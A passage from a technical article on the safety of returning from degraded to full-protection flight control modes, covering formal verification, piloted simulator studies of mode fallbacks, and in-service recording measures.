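The basic controller did worse than fixed control surfaces when its targets stayed constant. When the targets changed as a pilot's might, its margin more than doubled. The aggressive controller followed commands near the stall more accurately than the basic one, but its recoveries set off rapid oscillations. A control law that performs well in normal flight may therefore be a poor choice to return to in an upset.

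A reviewer could apply the method to the normal law at the moment it takes over, including its stored values and the delay in returning. If the aircraft can bank to 50 degrees in the degraded mode but the box ends at 41, the designer has to investigate the states between those angles or delay the return until the bank angle is inside the box. The box should also shrink by the possible error in each measurement.

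The box is an inner bound, so some states outside it may also be recoverable. In the basic controller's worst case with adjusted targets, the yaw rate exceeded its limit after 0.18 seconds, but the aircraft still recovered. The margin therefore depends on how strictly the analyst defines safety, as well as on how accurate the simulation is in a stall and whether the search found the nearest failing state.

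### What a proof can cover

Formal verification checks a mathematical model of the logic against a precise rule. For the aircraft in the test matrix, a rule could be

return at reading k ⇒ readings k − 99 to k are all good

A program called a model checker can examine every state the model can reach. Each state consists of the mode, the two timers, the validity of three sensors and the number of fallbacks. There are about 107,000 combinations, which a computer can cover quickly. Testing every sequence of readings would be impossible, since just 200 readings, each good or bad, give about 10⁶⁰ sequences.

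The same program can prove that a latched system never returns in flight. It can also check that the system always leaves an unlatched degraded mode after ten seconds of good data. This check would expose a missing return rule.

*Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) describes work to verify rules for engaging and disengaging control modes. Some rules covered the behaviour of the whole control system, but proving them required information about signals between its components, so the engineers divided them into smaller rules. One of these was that the altitude module sends no commands outside altitude mode. A return to full protection needs a similar guarantee, because the old and new controllers must not both command the aircraft.

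The proof treats "good" as a label on the data and cannot establish that the reading is correct. If the model allows only one spike per fault, it will miss a failure that needs two. The proof also does not cover how a pilot responds when the same stick movement suddenly has a different effect.

### What only pilots can test

In *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions* (2024), Horn, Lee and colleagues used a simulator with helicopter controls to test fallbacks on a five-seat electric aircraft design with four lift rotors and a propeller. In its augmented hover mode, the stick commands speed over the ground, and the aircraft holds its position when the pilot releases the stick. In the basic mode, the stick commands pitch and bank angles, so the pilot has to lean the aircraft into the wind.

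One test pilot rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and ratings up to 3.5 count as Level 1, the best of three levels. A second scale measured workload. A third, from A to H, rated the disturbance at the failure and the recovery separately, with A to D counting as minor. All tasks had a 15-knot crosswind.

| Task and mode | Handling | Workload | Disturbance / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
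| Hover, augmented | 3 | 3 | – |
| Hover, basic, stick re-trimmed | 3 | 4 | – |
| Hover, basic, stick held against its spring | 5 | 5 | – |
| Hover, augmented with fallback to basic | 5 | 5 | D / D |
| Landing approach, stick controls speed | 3 | 4 | – |
| The same, with fallback to basic | Not rated | Not rated | C / C |
| Landing approach, stick controls flight path | 5 and 7 | 6 and 6 | – |
| The same, with fallback to basic | 7 | 6 | A / D |

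In the hover, both modes were rated 3 when the pilot could prepare for them, but the rating worsened to 5 when the mode switched mid-task. Testing each mode separately would have missed this problem. After the switch, the stick position that had commanded a modest speed commanded a bank angle, so the aircraft accelerated. Horn and colleagues had matched the controllers' internal values to prevent a jump in the actuator commands, but this could not prevent the change in what the stick controlled.

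The smallest disturbance is not always the best result. On the approach, the pilot was holding the stick back to slow down in one design and forward to descend in the other. When the first design fell back, the nose rose sharply (a disturbance rated D in the text but C in the results table). When the second fell back, the aircraft hardly moved, but the pilot then had to change which hand controlled what. The pilot preferred the first because the nose-up movement made the aircraft climb away from the ground.

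The study did not test the return to the augmented mode. If that mode returned during a hover, a pilot holding the stick to one side against the wind would suddenly be commanding a sideways speed. A reviewer should repeat the test for the return, with several stick positions and several pilots. If one pilot in ten would mishandle the return, a test with one pilot has a 90% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 pilots to reduce that chance below 5%.

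Mansur and Schroeder show how to keep pilots from anticipating a test. They injected failures during a simulated combat mission in which five Army helicopter pilots also had to navigate, report and type. Each failure came without warning and left the affected axis in a simpler control mode. One pilot recovered from a roll failure with negligible effort when he reacted in about 0.25 seconds. When he took about 0.75 seconds to react to the same failure, he overcorrected, and the largest change in attitude was 39 degrees instead of 19. Another pilot never noticed a mild vertical failure.

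Military specifications once required that a failure cause only small, gradual motion. A later version dropped that wording because a noticeable jolt can alert the pilot. General Dynamics had suggested a minimum jolt after its experience with the B-58 bomber. A smooth return to full protection can also go unnoticed, but a clear sound or message can alert the crew without disturbing the aircraft. The test should measure how long pilots take to notice the return and whether they can then name the active mode.

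In *Flight control system mode transitions influence on handling qualities and task performance*, Reid, Rajagopal and Graf (1994) used formation flying and precision hover to study mode changes in a simulated fly-by-wire helicopter. Both tasks are suitable for testing the return to full protection because the pilot must constantly make small corrections, so even a slight change in the helicopter's response matters.

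### What to measure in service

Faults in service will differ from those the testers imagined. Umer's requirements include a timestamped record of mode changes, sensor readings and faults, stored in memory that survives a power loss. For return logic, the record also needs to include the result of every check that blocked a return, and each sensor's reading as well as the voted value.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible problem |
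|---|---|---|
| Time degraded after recovery | Time of return or landing minus the time the data became correct | Latch or confirmation window too strict |
| False returns | Returns made while the fault was still present, divided by all returns | Evidence of recovery too weak |
| Repeated switching | Fallbacks within a set time of a return, for example one minute | Thresholds too close or a persistent fault |
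| Crew awareness | Mode the crew believed was active, compared with the recorded mode | Unclear alerts or training |

To calculate the first two measures, analysts must determine afterwards when the data actually became correct, preferably from sensors that the return logic did not use. They should consider the two measures together, because a change that improves one often worsens the other. With the illustrative cruise values used earlier, one false return is as bad as 80 hours of unnecessary flight without protection.

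A single aircraft will make too few returns to show that false ones are rare, so operators should combine data from the whole fleet but keep data from different software versions separate. The recorder should select the events automatically, without needing a crew report.

Flight recorders don't store what pilots believed, but airlines can ask crews soon after an event which mode they thought they were in, which protections they expected and when they noticed the change. Memory is unreliable, so simulator instructors should ask the same questions during training, while the mode is still active.
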